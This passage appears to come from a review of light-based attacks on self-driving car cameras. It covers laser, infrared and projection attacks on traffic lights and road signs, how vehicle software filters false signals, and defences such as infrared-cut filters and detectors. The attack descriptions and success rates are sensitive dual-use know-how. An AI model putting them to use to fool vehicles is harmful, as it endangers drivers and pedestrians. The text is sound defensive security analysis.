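More power can overcome daylight and distance, but it also makes a laser more dangerous. Yan and colleagues illustrate the hazard in a footnote to their roadside test. They assume a laser of one watt whose beam is 15 centimetres wide at 40 metres, and estimate how much of its light would pass through an opening eight millimetres wide, slightly larger than a fully open pupil:

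power through the opening = laser power × (width of the opening ÷ width of the beam)²

At 40 metres the opening is about a nineteenth as wide as the beam, so it lets in about 1/350 of the light, or 2.8 milliwatts. The footnote treats the beam's width as proportional to distance.

| Distance | Beam width | Power through the opening | Figure in the footnote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 15 cm | 2.8 mW | 2.9 mW |
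| 20 m | 7.5 cm | 11 mW | 11.4 mW |
| 10 m | 3.75 cm | 46 mW | 213.3 mW |

The last figure in the footnote is wrong. The ratio of the widths at ten metres is 0.213, which Yan and colleagues evidently forgot to square. Squaring it gives 0.046, or 46 milliwatts. Even that may be somewhat high, because the beam was already 0.8 centimetres wide at the start. Including that width makes the beam about 4.4 centimetres wide at ten metres and lowers the result to about 34 milliwatts.

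Official laser classes provide a scale for comparing these numbers. For a continuous visible beam, the international standard IEC 60825-1 and the American rules set the same power limits but name some classes differently.

| International class | Power of a continuous visible beam | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Up to 1 mW | Blinking or looking away normally protects the eye |
| 3R | Up to 5 mW | Direct viewing can exceed the safe limit, but the risk of injury is low |
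| 3B | Up to 500 mW | Direct viewing is normally hazardous |
| 4 | Above 500 mW | Scattered light can also injure eyes, and the beam can burn skin or start fires |

The 2.8 milliwatts at 40 metres would fall within the Class 3R limits, and the 11 and 46 milliwatts within the Class 3B limits. This comparison is only a guide to the danger at each distance, because the class describes the laser itself. A one-watt laser is a Class 4 product however far away the car is.

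Safety standards assume a pupil seven millimetres wide. By the same arithmetic, the light entering such a pupil would stay above one milliwatt, the Class 2 limit, until about 60 metres from the laser. The roadside tests took place at 40 to 80 metres, so a driver in the beam could have received more than the limit at the shorter distances. Yan and colleagues warn that looking into the beam for a long time could damage passengers' eyes, and call for laser goggles in all such experiments. Glare could also dazzle a driver at levels too low to injure the eye.

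Infrared lasers are more dangerous than visible ones because people do not blink or turn away from light they cannot see. This is why Class 2 covers only visible lasers. Infrared LEDs and lamps spread their light more widely and are usually less dangerous at a distance, but a powerful one can still harm someone who looks into it up close without noticing that it is on.

### How long the range lasts

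A range in metres becomes easier to judge as time:

time in range = distance ÷ speed

At 50 kilometres an hour a car covers 13.9 metres per second, so ten metres last 0.7 seconds.

| Stretch of road | At 10 km/h | At 30 km/h | At 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 3.6 s | 1.2 s | 0.7 s |
| 12 m | 4.3 s | 1.4 s | 0.9 s |
| 30 m | 10.8 s | 3.6 s | 2.2 s |
| 40 m | 14.4 s | 4.8 s | 2.9 s |

The usable time is often shorter, because a roadside sign or lamp leaves the camera's view before the car reaches it. Zimmer and colleagues omitted one camera position, four metres before the sign and 2.5 metres to the side, because the sign was no longer fully in the picture. If a ten-metre range loses its last four metres this way, only 0.4 seconds remain at 50 kilometres an hour. Light shone into the lens also loses its effect at steep angles. In their stationary tests, Yan and colleagues found that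 the laser's angle mattered more than its distance, and most successes occurred within 45 degrees of the direction the camera pointed.

At higher speeds, the camera also captures fewer images in which the attack has to work. Zimmer and colleagues describe a drive in which the classifier gave the chosen false label in all but one of 163 frames. This matches their highest success rate, 99.4%, which comes from the drives at 10 kilometres an hour. At 50 kilometres an hour, the camera would capture about 33 frames on the same stretch of road. The attacker would not have to sustain the false label for as long, but would have less time to recover from a bad start.

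Where on the approach a car misreads a sign matters as much as how long the misreading lasts. Suppose the car's software takes half a second to react and the car then brakes hard. From 50 kilometres an hour, it needs about 19 metres to stop, including seven before the brakes act. If the software reads a stop sign correctly at 30 metres and starts to brake, a false label at ten metres may come too late to matter. But if it misreads the sign until the car is ten metres away, the car cannot stop in time.

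The driving tests by Sato and colleagues began 12 metres from the sign. At their top speed of 13 kilometres an hour, a car needs less than three metres to stop, so the tests covered the important part of the approach, where the car still has room to stop at the sign. At 50 kilometres an hour a car needs 19 metres, so the tests would have missed that part. The tests by Zimmer and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues began at 30 and 32 metres, which would leave a car at 50 kilometres an hour less than a second before it had to brake. GhostStripe, the attack tested by Guo and colleagues, was weakest in those first metres. Zimmer and colleagues give only an average for each whole approach, so it is unclear how well their infrared patterns worked there.

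## Whether a whole vehicle accepts the false signal

Most success rates in these experiments measure how often recognition software assigns a wrong label. A vehicle may check that label against a map, earlier frames and other sensors before passing it to the planner, the software that decides how the car should move. These checks can stop a false signal, but some can also prolong it.

### How Apollo handles a traffic light

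Apollo's *Traffic Light Perception*, Baidu's guide to version 2.0 of its driving software, describes how the software starts from a map to find traffic lights in the camera image. The map stores the 3D positions of four points on each light's outline. The software uses the car's position to calculate where those points should appear in the camera image. It then searches a larger area around them, because the map, the position and the camera's alignment can all be slightly wrong.

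If the map shows no traffic light on a stretch of road, the software does not search for one, so it would ignore a false red lamp at the kerb. The map does not protect against a false glow inside a real traffic light or a coloured stripe across one.

If the search area contains more lights than the map predicts, the software selects among them by detection score, position and shape. A second network then classifies the colour, and a final step compares the result with earlier ones.

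| New result | Earlier status | Status passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Red | Green |
| Red | Green | Red |
| Yellow | Red | Red |
| Black or unknown | Red, and certain for some time | Red |
| Black or unknown | Nothing certain | Black or unknown |

Apollo's final step mainly fills gaps. If glare briefly hides a red light, the car continues to treat it as red. It also treats a red lamp as red when a green laser tints it amber, because yellow does not follow red in the sequence Apollo assumes. But Apollo accepts a new green result without a second frame to confirm it. It also skips some frames to save computing power, so a false result can stand until Apollo analyses another one.

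These rules are consistent with the simulation by Yan and colleagues, in which Apollo reacted to a false colour in less than half a second. But the guide covers an old version, and later versions may have stricter checks.

The planner uses the traffic light's recognised status to decide how the car moves. According to Autoware's *traffic light design*, that system's planner takes the stop line from the map and sets a stopping point if the most reliable recognition result is red. If the car is travelling faster than 2 metres per second, the planner first uses a formula to judge whether the car should pass instead. A false red that appears very late may therefore not make the car stop.

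Other planners respond differently to the same label. The Model Y manual page *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* describes a Tesla feature that slows the car for every traffic light it detects, including green lights and lights that are off. Making a red light look green to the camera would not by itself stop the car from slowing down, but a false light of any colour could cause unnecessary braking.

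### What radar, lidar and a second camera can confirm

Radar and lidar can detect the housing of a traffic light, but the housing returns much the same echo whichever lamp is lit. A standard traffic light's state can only be perceived visually, according to *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection* (Fairfield and Urmson, 2011), a Google paper based on more than four thousand mapped lights. A map does not help either, because it stores where the lamps are and which lanes they control, but not which lamp is lit.

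Radar and lidar are more useful when the camera reports an obstacle that does not exist, such as a pedestrian projected onto the road. The sensors' results then conflict, and the car's designers have to decide in advance which result the car should act on. Suppose a camera and a lidar make independent errors, and each misses 2% of real pedestrians and reports a false one in 1% of empty scenes.

| Rule | Real pedestrians missed | Empty scenes with a false pedestrian |
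|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must agree | 3.96% | 0.01% |
| Either sensor is enough | 0.04% | 1.99% |

Requiring agreement removes almost all the false pedestrians, but the car then misses about 100 times as many real ones. A car maker therefore has a good safety reason to accept some false obstacles.

The arithmetic also applies only if nobody deceives both sensors at once. In *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) simulated false camera and lidar readings that were consistent with each other, and report that these could defeat the software that combines the two sensors. They did not carry out a physical attack on a vehicle.

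A second camera can confirm a lamp's colour only if the false light does not also affect its image. Apollo 2.0 has a telephoto camera and a wide-angle one, but it analyses only one image at a time, from the camera with the longest focal length that can see all the lights. The wide-angle camera therefore provides a wider view but no check on the telephoto image.

Even if the software compared the two images, both would show the same glowing lamp or altered sign. The comparison would help more against a laser shone into one lens, if the other lens was outside the beam.

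### Agreement over several frames

Software can also wait until several frames agree before it accepts a new label. Suppose an attack fools 30% of frames and each frame is independent of the others. The chance that five given frames in a row are all wrong is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.00243, or 0.24%

At 30 frames per second, five frames take a sixth of a second. An approach to a junction lasts much longer, so the attacker has many chances to cause a run of five wrong frames. In three seconds the camera records 90 frames, and the chance of at least one such run is about 14%.

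But errors in real frames are not independent. The light, the viewing angle and the camera's settings hardly change in a thirtieth of a second, so a frame is more likely to be wrong if the one before it was. Other errors recur at regular intervals. Three attacks that each cause errors in 30% of frames could therefore have very different chances of passing a five-frame check.

| Pattern of errors | Chance that five given frames are all wrong |
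|---|---|
| Every frame independent | 0.24% |
| All frames wrong in 30% of approaches, none in the rest | 30% |
| Three wrong frames, then seven correct ones, repeatedly | 0% |

In the driving test with the spinning infrared display, errors in different frames were far from independent. One network's error rate was more than twice as high on one run as on another. Each run lasted more than ten seconds, which is enough frames that independent errors would have produced nearly the same rate each time. The conditions during each approach evidently had a large effect on the error rate.

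Waiting for more frames also delays the response to a genuine signal. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about seven metres during a half-second wait.

Many systems also track objects by linking detections of the same object across frames. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers and traces how errors pass from one part of a vehicle's software to the next. In its scheme, tracking can turn an error that appears in many frames into a continuous one, because the tracker carries the false object across the gaps. An error in a single frame is too brief to have this effect.

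In the printed-patch tests by Pavlitska and colleagues, the research car's software analysed two camera streams with separate networks. The software filtered out lights that did not exist and marked hidden ones as "unknown". To change the car's decision, the patch had to produce the same false colour and the same arrow direction over several frames.

When the patch did this, the software identified the red light as green at medium distances and the car kept its speed. Closer than seven metres, the result sometimes switched rapidly between red and green, and the car alternated between holding its speed and braking fully. Within two metres, the software always recognised the red light, but too late for the car to stop before the line.

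### Projected images that a Tesla accepted

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested two commercial advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) with projected images, which have no depth. On a closed road, they projected a picture of a pedestrian in front of a Tesla Model X with its cruise control set to 29 kilometres per hour. The car treated the picture as an obstacle and braked to 23 kilometres per hour. A Mobileye 630, which warns the driver but does not control the car, issued false notifications when shown a projected road sign.

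In another test, the team inserted a stop sign into half a second of an advertisement and played it on a television in the middle of a closed road. The Tesla, which was using its Autopilot driver-assistance system, stopped in the road. In *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) describe the images in these attacks as lasting "a few milliseconds", but this one lasted 500 milliseconds, long enough for an attentive driver to notice.

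The Tesla had radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras. Nassi and colleagues conclude that when the sensors disagreed, the car treated the image as real. They suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy, but could not inspect Tesla's software. The calculations for the two pedestrian rules show why a designer might choose such a policy.

The pedestrian test supports this explanation better than the television test does. The projected figure had no body to reflect radar waves or ultrasound, so those sensors had nothing to detect there. The television was a real object in the road, but neither radar nor ultrasound could show whether the sign on it was genuine.

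In a separate test with a screen two metres from the car, the Tesla detected every stop sign that stayed visible for more than about 0.4 seconds. If the car waited for several frames to agree, those frames spanned less than half a second. Such a short wait lets the car respond quickly to real signs but leaves little time to recognise a false one.

These tests are at least six years old, and Tesla has since changed its hardware and software. The newer hardware may not make this kind of error less likely. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) point out in *PaniCar* that the industry is moving towards systems that rely on cameras without radar or ultrasonic sensors. A car without these sensors cannot use them to reject a flat image, although it can still estimate depth by comparing camera images.

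### Commercial cars that remember road signs

The study by Wang, Xie and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, is the broadest of these tests on production cars. The team used printed stickers rather than light to try to stop cars recognising road signs. Earlier papers had reported that such stickers worked an average of 51.6% of the time on recognition software they had not been designed for, so the team tested whether results from research software carry over to cars on sale.

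The researchers drove four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years towards signs at 8 kilometres per hour on sunny afternoons. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits. The researchers tested three kinds of sticker, each designed using two different networks, which made 30 combinations of car, sign, sticker and network. The attack failed on every attempt in 28 of them. In the other two, which both involved the stop sign and the same car, it succeeded on all three attempts.

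The overall success rate was 6.67%, about an eighth of the rate in the original papers. Flickering LEDs or infrared patterns might do better or worse than stickers. The result is still good evidence that a high success rate with research software does not predict the rate for a particular car, and that some cars are much easier to fool than others.

Wang, Xie and colleagues traced part of the difference to the way many cars keep a sign in memory until they pass it. They showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds, whereas an ordinary tracker typically drops an object within three seconds. The evidence is stronger for speed limits, which all three capable cars retained, than for stop signs, which one of two capable cars retained.

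This memory has opposite effects on hiding a sign and inventing one. To hide a sign, an attack has to succeed every time the car could recognise it. To create a sign, it has to succeed only once. If the moments are independent:

chance of hiding the sign throughout = (success rate at each moment)ⁿ

chance of creating a sign at least once = 1 − (1 − success rate at each moment)ⁿ

where n is the number of moments at which the car could store a sign. The results for ten such moments are:

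| Success rate at each moment | Sign hidden throughout | False sign stored at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | Almost 100% |

These figures assume that the attack's success at each moment is independent of the others, as the five-frame calculation does. If an attack either works at all ten moments or fails at all ten, hiding a sign and creating one are equally likely to succeed. Wang, Xie and colleagues prove that, for the same success rate at each moment, hiding is never easier than creating. When they accounted for memory, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a reported range of about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less.

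If a car remembers a road sign until it has passed it, a false sign detected in only a few frames could affect the car for longer than those frames last, and the car might ignore a brief failure to detect a real sign. The same kind of memory would not suit traffic lights, because a car stopped at a red light would still remember it as red after it turned green and could never move off.

The study recorded what each car displayed, not how the car drove, and the team made only three attempts with each combination. The claim that the results apply to at least 33.2% of sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023 is too strong, because that share includes every car sold by five brands and the team tested only one model from each of four. Software updates may have changed those four models since, and the results may not hold for cars sold in 2025 and 2026.

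### How little research covers the whole vehicle

Zhang and colleagues write that a successful attack on one component does not guarantee harm to the whole system. For example, a false obstacle far ahead normally causes hard braking only if the software predicts that it will soon be in the car's way. They add that earlier surveys rarely assessed the complete path from the sensor to the vehicle's movement.

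Khan and colleagues found a similar gap in 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception. Most tested attacks on one sensor in isolation, and only a few examined software that combines several. Khan and colleagues also list limited real-world testing and short evaluation periods among the field's main weaknesses. The infrared test on the Tesla Model 3 and Nassi and colleagues' experiments are unusual among the light experiments because they used complete production cars.

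Simulation can supply part of the missing evidence. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) bypassed the camera and fed false information directly to the software controlling a simulated car. They ran 18,356 simulations of the car crossing a junction without traffic lights and introduced errors in 9,661 of them. Missed objects and phantom objects both significantly raised the odds of a collision. A gradual error in the reported position of other vehicles brought the car closer to them but did not significantly raise those odds.

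The simulation is good evidence that false objects can cause crashes as well as unnecessary stops. It does not estimate how often light could produce such objects, because every error in the simulation had already passed the checks that might have stopped it.

The review by Zhang and colleagues also leaves out driving systems in which one neural network turns camera images directly into driving commands. Such systems may have no separate traffic-light label for other software to check, so results from Apollo may not apply to them. Researchers would have to measure how false light affects the car's driving.

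### Accidental errors on public roads

Ordinary light has produced false signals without an attacker. In July 2021, Jalopnik's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light* described a video in which a Tesla's screen repeatedly showed the low, yellowish Moon as a traffic light. The driver said the car "wanted to keep slowing down". A Business Insider article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, adds that owners had seen their cars misread billboards and Burger King signs.

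In the driver's video, the Moon looked the same in frame after frame, so a check for steady results would have supported the false reading. A map check like Apollo's would have rejected it wherever the map showed no traffic light. Software could also have checked whether the supposed light grew in the image as the car moved forward, as a real traffic light would but the Moon would not. One driver's video does not show how common the error was.

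Emergency lights cause the opposite error, in which software fails to detect a real vehicle. Feldman and colleagues used a 2023 Tesla Model 3, a car from an unnamed manufacturer and five driver-assistance devices to record a parked car with flashing lights on its roof. They analysed the recordings with four widely used detectors. For the Tesla recording, the detectors' confidence that a car was present stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but repeatedly dropped with them on, to below 0.4 in three of the detectors.

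The confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, and a light sensor measured the same rhythm in the lamps. This is strong evidence that the flashing caused the errors. It is also a real example of errors that are not independent from frame to frame. With red and blue lights, one detector's confidence was below 0.4 in about 20% of frames. If a camera recorded 30 frames per second and the low-confidence frames were consecutive within each flash cycle, the detector would lose the car for four or five frames in a row. If errors were independent and occurred at the same rate, the chance of losing the car in all of four given frames would be only 0.16%.

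Feldman and colleagues also applied three trackers to one recording, and none made up for the lost detections. Tracking can still bridge gaps, since trackers differ in how long they keep reporting an object that the detector no longer finds. The effect on detection was greatest in the dark, and bright daylight largely removed it.

Feldman and colleagues began the research because of 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, told the team it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to emergency flashing lights in some circumstances. Neither that reply nor the experiment establishes that flashing lights caused the 16 crashes. Investigators identified driver distraction as a primary cause, and the team warns that Tesla's own detectors may behave differently from the ones it tested.

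### Evidence of malicious use

The documented road incidents involving misread lights were accidents. Feldman and colleagues describe how someone could deliberately misuse emergency lights, but give no example of anyone doing so. In response to their findings, Tesla said that "adversarial modifications to the environment" were outside the scope of its programme of rewards for reporting security flaws.

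Nassi and colleagues wrote in an abstract that attacks of this kind had not yet been encountered in the wild. The IACR (2020), an association of cryptography researchers, published the abstract in January 2020. The statement is almost seven years old, so it cannot rule out later cases.

Such an attack would also be hard to recognise afterwards. Nassi and colleagues point out that a projected image, unlike a sticker on a sign, leaves no physical evidence at the scene. If a car braked for a false light on a public road, investigators might have to rely on the car's own camera recordings to find out why.

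## Filters, shutters and detection as defences

A car maker can block an attacker's light before it reaches the sensor, change how the sensor records it, or use software to look for traces of it in the image. Each approach works against only some kinds of light, and researchers have usually tested a defence only on the attack they designed it for.

### Infrared-cut filters

The infrared-cut filter has the clearest test result of any hardware defence. Kühr and colleagues recorded their spinning infrared display using one type of Sony sensor, with and without the filter. Two networks misread the road sign behind the display in every unfiltered image, but both read it correctly in every filtered image, with an average confidence of about 93%. A second display pattern gave the same result.

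The test covered one sensor and one wavelength, 860 nanometres. The result should hold for infrared lamps and lasers if the filter blocks their wavelength. An infrared-blocking filter does not stop visible light from lasers, projectors or flickering coloured LEDs.

The main drawback of an infrared filter is poorer night vision. Moonlight, headlights and halogen lamps give off infrared, as Wang and colleagues point out, and an unfiltered camera can use it to take brighter pictures with shorter exposures. Sato and colleagues write that a filter gives up this advantage, but still recommend that car makers fit one or adopt another adequate defence. The infrared studies describe the loss without measuring how many more pedestrians or signs a filtered camera would miss at night.

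Wang and colleagues also argue that a filter makes the camera's colours inaccurate, although makers usually fit one to keep colours accurate. A camera tuned without a filter would only need its colour settings recalibrated if one were added.

Zimmer and colleagues tried protecting the road sign instead, with a film that absorbs infrared, but the film made the sign considerably harder to recognise in ordinary light. They also mention new sensors that are meant to show natural colours by day and stay sensitive to infrared at night. These sensors might still record an infrared attack after dark, when several of the published attacks worked best.

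### What a filter costs

In 2021 Wang and colleagues estimated that a car camera costs about $1,000 and a filter $100 to $150, so a filter would add 10% to 15% to the price of each camera. Filters for a car with six cameras would cost $600 to $900.

These prices are a poor guide to what a car maker would pay, because they come from a retailer's page for a depth-camera starter kit and a catalogue of optical parts. Zimmer and colleagues repeated in 2025 that filters would add significant costs, but they cited the 2021 paper, so theirs is not a second estimate.

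Prices for small camera modules suggest a much lower figure. Raspberry Pi launched its Camera Module 3 in 2023 at $25, with or without a filter. Zimmer and colleagues used the version without one. A filter for a car camera may cost more because the camera has to survive heat, cold and years of vibration, but 10% to 15% is probably still far too high for mass production.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a car maker could make up for the night vision lost to the filters by adding a lidar, which they price at about $5,000. If a car needed a lidar for this, the filters would be a small part of the total cost. The loss of night vision is therefore a better reason than price for leaving the filters out.

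### Shutters and row order

A global shutter prevents laser stripes but not blinding, and it makes no difference against a steady light, as Wang and colleagues note about their infrared LEDs. It also leaves less space for collecting light, because each pixel has to store its charge until the sensor reads it.

The researchers who used laser stripes to recolour traffic lights proposed two changes to the rolling shutter instead. The sensor could expose its rows in random order or start each frame at a random row. They simulated only the first.

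Suppose a laser pulse marks 108 of a sensor's 1,080 rows, and a traffic lamp is nine rows high in the image.

| Order of exposure | Effect on the lamp |
|---|---|
| Top to bottom | All nine rows change colour if the stripe lands on the lamp |
| Random starting row | All nine rows change colour in a little under one frame in ten, at unpredictable times |
| Random row order | On average, about one of the nine rows changes colour in each frame |

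With a random row order, the chance that the pulse marks all nine rows is about one in a billion. In the simulation, the stripe broke up into thin lines across the picture. The team showed this picture but gave no recognition rates for it.

Random row order would also distort moving objects. If the sensor takes 30 milliseconds to read a frame, it could expose two neighbouring rows almost 30 milliseconds apart. A cyclist who crosses the image at 300 pixels per second moves about nine pixels in that time, so the cyclist's outline would become jagged. A random starting row would cause only one such jump between neighbouring rows in each frame. Both ideas need a redesigned sensor or new control of its readout, so neither would be a simple fix for cars already on the road.

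### Rejecting an inconsistent exposure

High-dynamic-range imaging can defend against some strong lights. In a 2024 survey, Kühr and colleagues used a laboratory camera system to show how it can reduce blinding. But the pulsed light of FLASH can disturb high-dynamic-range cameras that merge several exposures.

Domeke and colleagues therefore developed a check that runs before the software merges the exposures. It compares the brightness of each exposure with a clean or recent reference. If one differs too much, the software leaves it out, or gives it almost no weight, and builds the picture from the others.

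In 756 test cases, the check rejected every affected exposure and no clean ones. Even with perfect detection, the median error in the picture's brightness was still 12.60%, down from 60.46%.

The test was much simpler than the conditions a real camera faces. The team generated sets of three exposures from simulated night scenes, and the false light always affected only the longest exposure. The check can reject only one exposure, and the team did not test it against light that disturbs several.

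Domeke and colleagues acknowledge that a sudden but harmless change in lighting could also make the exposures disagree. This might happen when a car leaves a tunnel. The simulated scenes produced no false rejections, but they do not show how often false rejections would occur on a road.

The check added a median delay of about 109 milliseconds per frame, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 1.5 metres. A camera taking 30 frames a second produces one every 33 milliseconds, so this unoptimised prototype could not keep up. A version built into the camera's processor could be much faster.

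Domeke and colleagues also suggest slightly randomising the exposure timing or having the camera light the scene itself, but they tested neither idea.

### The dispute over reflected infrared

Wang and colleagues designed software to detect the infrared LEDs that their 2021 attack used. They assumed that a camera can record infrared directly from a lamp but not after it reflects off another object. The software first finds lights that look roughly red, then searches nearby surfaces, preferably the road, for a reflection of each one. If it finds no reflection, it treats the light as infrared and warns the driver.

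The evidence for the assumption is a test with white and green walls. The camera recorded visible magenta light reflected from both walls, but no reflected infrared at 850 nanometres. Wang and colleagues explain that surfaces absorb more infrared than visible light. One of their two references for this is a study of how water absorbs light, which gives little support for a claim about walls and roads.

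Later experiments show that the assumption does not always hold. Sato and colleagues made cameras misread signs with a reflected infrared laser. Zimmer and colleagues did the same with an ordinary infrared lamp, so the effect does not require a laser. Kühr and colleagues also saw infrared from their LEDs reflecting off the surroundings in the unfiltered picture.

Sato and colleagues repeat the claim that infrared sources do not reflect off roads, and do not present their result as a contradiction. They argue only that the 2021 detector cannot protect signs, because a sign is not a light source.

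Differences between materials could explain part of the conflict. Wang and colleagues knew that some surfaces reflect infrared, and their software ignores car bodies, road signs and mirrors. But white paint generally reflects near-infrared well, so it is surprising that the white wall showed nothing.

The camera is a more likely explanation. The wall test used a Sony IMX689, a phone sensor, and phone cameras normally have an infrared-cut filter. Suppose an unfiltered camera would record the lit wall at 100 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the LED itself at 100,000 if the scale had no upper limit. A filter that lets through 1% of the infrared would reduce the wall to 1, which is too faint to notice, and the LED to 1,000, which still saturates the pixel. The camera would then record the LED but not its reflection, as Wang and colleagues observed.

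Repeating the wall test with an unfiltered camera would check this explanation. If it is correct, the detector could fail on unfiltered cameras, which are the most exposed to infrared attacks. These cameras would also record the reflection, so the software could accept the false lamp as genuine.

The detector's results were modest. Wang and colleagues measured its performance by the area under a curve that plots detected attacks against false alarms, where guessing would score 0.5. The complete detector scored 0.82, meaning that it would rate a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine light 82% of the time. The parts that find lights and exclude reflective materials each scored 0.99, so most of the difficulty lay in finding and matching the reflections. Wang and colleagues attribute this difficulty to other light on the road at night. In daylight, a genuine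 red lamp hardly brightens the road below it, which could cause further false alarms.

### Looking for traces on a road sign

Sato and colleagues based their own detector on the grainy speckle in reflected laser light. The software crops the image to the sign and selects areas with the false colours that infrared produces in that camera. It then checks whether those areas contain unusually fine detail.

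Zimmer and colleagues needed a different detector to catch their infrared lamp attack. They used Segment Anything, a neural network that divides an image into separate shapes, and counted the shapes on each sign. Their infrared pattern adds many small shapes that ordinary signs lack.

The detector that Kühr and colleagues designed for their spinning display looks for a very bright area surrounded by pixels with more red and blue than green. The edge of the infrared display has this magenta tint in their camera's images.

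| Detector and test | Attacked images caught | Clean images wrongly flagged | Number of clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser speckle, day | 96% | 2.7% | 75 |
| Laser speckle, night | 92% | 6.7% | 75 |
| Shape count, stationary camera | 98% | 0% | 54 |
| Shape count, moving car | 75% | 3.4% | 476 |
| Magenta edge, spinning display | 55–99% | Less than 0.01% | About 27,000 |

The speckle detector caught 72 of 75 attacked images by day and wrongly flagged two of 75 clean ones. At night it caught 69 and wrongly flagged five. In their introduction, Sato and colleagues pair the daytime detection rate of 96% with the night-time false alarm rate of 6.7%, which makes the daytime result look worse than it was. All the images came from one camera, and the team had measured the false colours in its own outdoor experiments, so another camera would need new measurements.

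The shape counter was much less reliable in a moving car, where it missed a quarter of the attacked images. Zimmer and colleagues attribute this to pictures taken from up to 30 metres away, in which the sign was small. These distant pictures matter most for braking in time. The team also set separate thresholds for the stationary and moving tests, and chose both using the same images it used to report the results. A car would need a rule that worked at every distance and on signs it had never encountered.

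The magenta-edge detector had by far the fewest false alarms, with two in about 27,000 images. But the clean images came from the team's own test recordings of two signs, so this is weak evidence of how the detector would respond to brake lights, neon advertising or sun on a wet sign.

Display size does not explain the variation in its detection rate either. Kühr and colleagues write that the rate falls for smaller displays, but on the speed-limit sign it was 66% for a 10-centimetre display, 55% for a 20-centimetre display and 78% for a 30-centimetre display. The rate for the portable 15-centimetre display was 98%.

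Zimmer and colleagues also tried general defences on simulated attacks in very dim light. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 95% of the time. Smoothing the image reduced this to 62% or 68%, depending on the method, and training the network on attacked images reduced it to 63%. The shape counter did much better, but it was tested on real photographs taken in brighter surroundings, so the results are not directly comparable.

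They also argue that comparing successive frames would rarely expose their attack, because the false label stayed the same in almost every frame. This is plausible, but they did not test the attack against any published frame-comparison system.

### What a certified defence promises

Some defences have a mathematical guarantee. Sato and colleagues tested one called PatchCleanser, which protects against changes confined to a small area, or patch, of the image. It covers parts of the image with blank masks and classifies each masked version. If the masks are large enough, at least one hides the whole patch.

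PatchCleanser certifies an image if the classifier gives the same label for every pair of masks. No patch up to the assumed size can then change the label the defence gives that image. The certified label can still be wrong. In one test, the classifier labelled every masked version of a stop sign as a yield sign, so PatchCleanser certified "yield".

The method works best on objects that remain recognisable when partly covered, such as a dog or a chair, but a road sign's meaning can depend on one small detail. If a mask hides the left side of the 3 on a 35 mph sign, the number may look like 85.

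Sato and colleagues tested two mask sizes on simulated laser attacks. The table gives averages for four combinations of sign and classifier.

| | Small mask, no attack | Small mask, attack | Large mask, no attack | Large mask, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without PatchCleanser | 95% | 29% | 95% | 29% |
| Correct with PatchCleanser | 82% | 4% | 66% | 4% |
| Correct label certified | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
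| Wrong label certified | 13% | 54% | 29% | 71% |

The paper's summary figure is that PatchCleanser wrongly certified at least 33.5% of cases. This is the average of 13% and 54%, so it combines attacked and unattacked signs. It also comes from the small mask, which was nine pixels wide. The simulated laser spot was about ten pixels wide, so the mask could not cover it and the guarantee did not apply to those attacks.

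The large mask was 12 pixels wide and could cover the spot, but it also hid more of the sign. It led to wrong certificates in 50% of cases on average. Even without an attack, the method reduced accuracy from 95% to 82% or 66%, which is the best evidence that it does not suit road signs.

The guarantee does not cover an infrared pattern across the whole sign, like that of Zimmer and colleagues, because a mask large enough to hide the pattern would also hide the sign.

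### Detecting lens ghosts

Better lens coatings can weaken the ghosts that an attacker uses to project a picture into the camera. A ghost's light reflects twice inside the lens, so cutting the reflection at each surface from 1% to 0.2% makes the ghost 25 times fainter. A lens hood can block light from a projector outside the camera's view. Neither measure would stop a strong enough projector within the view.

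In 2023, Man and colleagues proposed a software check that looks for ghosts overlapping recognised objects and compares successive frames to remove false alarms. They report a worst-case equal error rate of 5%, which means that at that setting the check misses 5% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of genuine objects.

This check has an advantage over a search for strange colours or shapes, because a ghost's position depends on where its light source is. It would not help against a laser on a traffic light or infrared on a sign, since neither attack relies on a ghost.

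### Comparing cameras and responding to an alarm

A car could detect infrared light by comparing images from two cameras, one with an infrared-blocking filter and one without. A red lamp or pattern that appeared only in the unfiltered image would probably be infrared. The unfiltered camera would still provide night vision. The paired pictures from Kühr and colleagues suggest that this could work, but the researchers did not test it as a detector. The comparison would miss a false signal made with visible light, because both cameras would record it.

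The car also needs a rule for handling conflicts between its sources of information. One cautious rule is to obey the lower speed limit. If the map gives 30 kilometres per hour and the camera detects a false 80, the car stays at 30. But if the map gives 80 and the camera detects a false 20, the car slows sharply, which may be what the attacker wants. Zimmer and colleagues expect that a real car would probably brake in this case.

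False alarms make this harder. If a car passes 200 signs a day and checks one image of each, the speckle detector's daytime false-alarm rate of 2.7% would produce about five false alarms a day. The magenta-edge detector's rate of two in 27,000 would produce about one every two months.

Real attacks are probably so rare that almost every alarm would be false. If attackers altered one sign in a million, the speckle detector would raise about 28,000 false alarms for each attack it caught. Requiring an alarm in several frames would help only partly, because false alarms also tend to persist across frames.

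A car should therefore not brake hard at every alarm. It could slow down gently, take another reading as it gets closer, or ask the driver to check. These responses do little harm if the alarm is false, but they give less protection if the attack is real. A driverless car has no driver to ask, so it might have to slow down more often.

### What regulations and laser laws require

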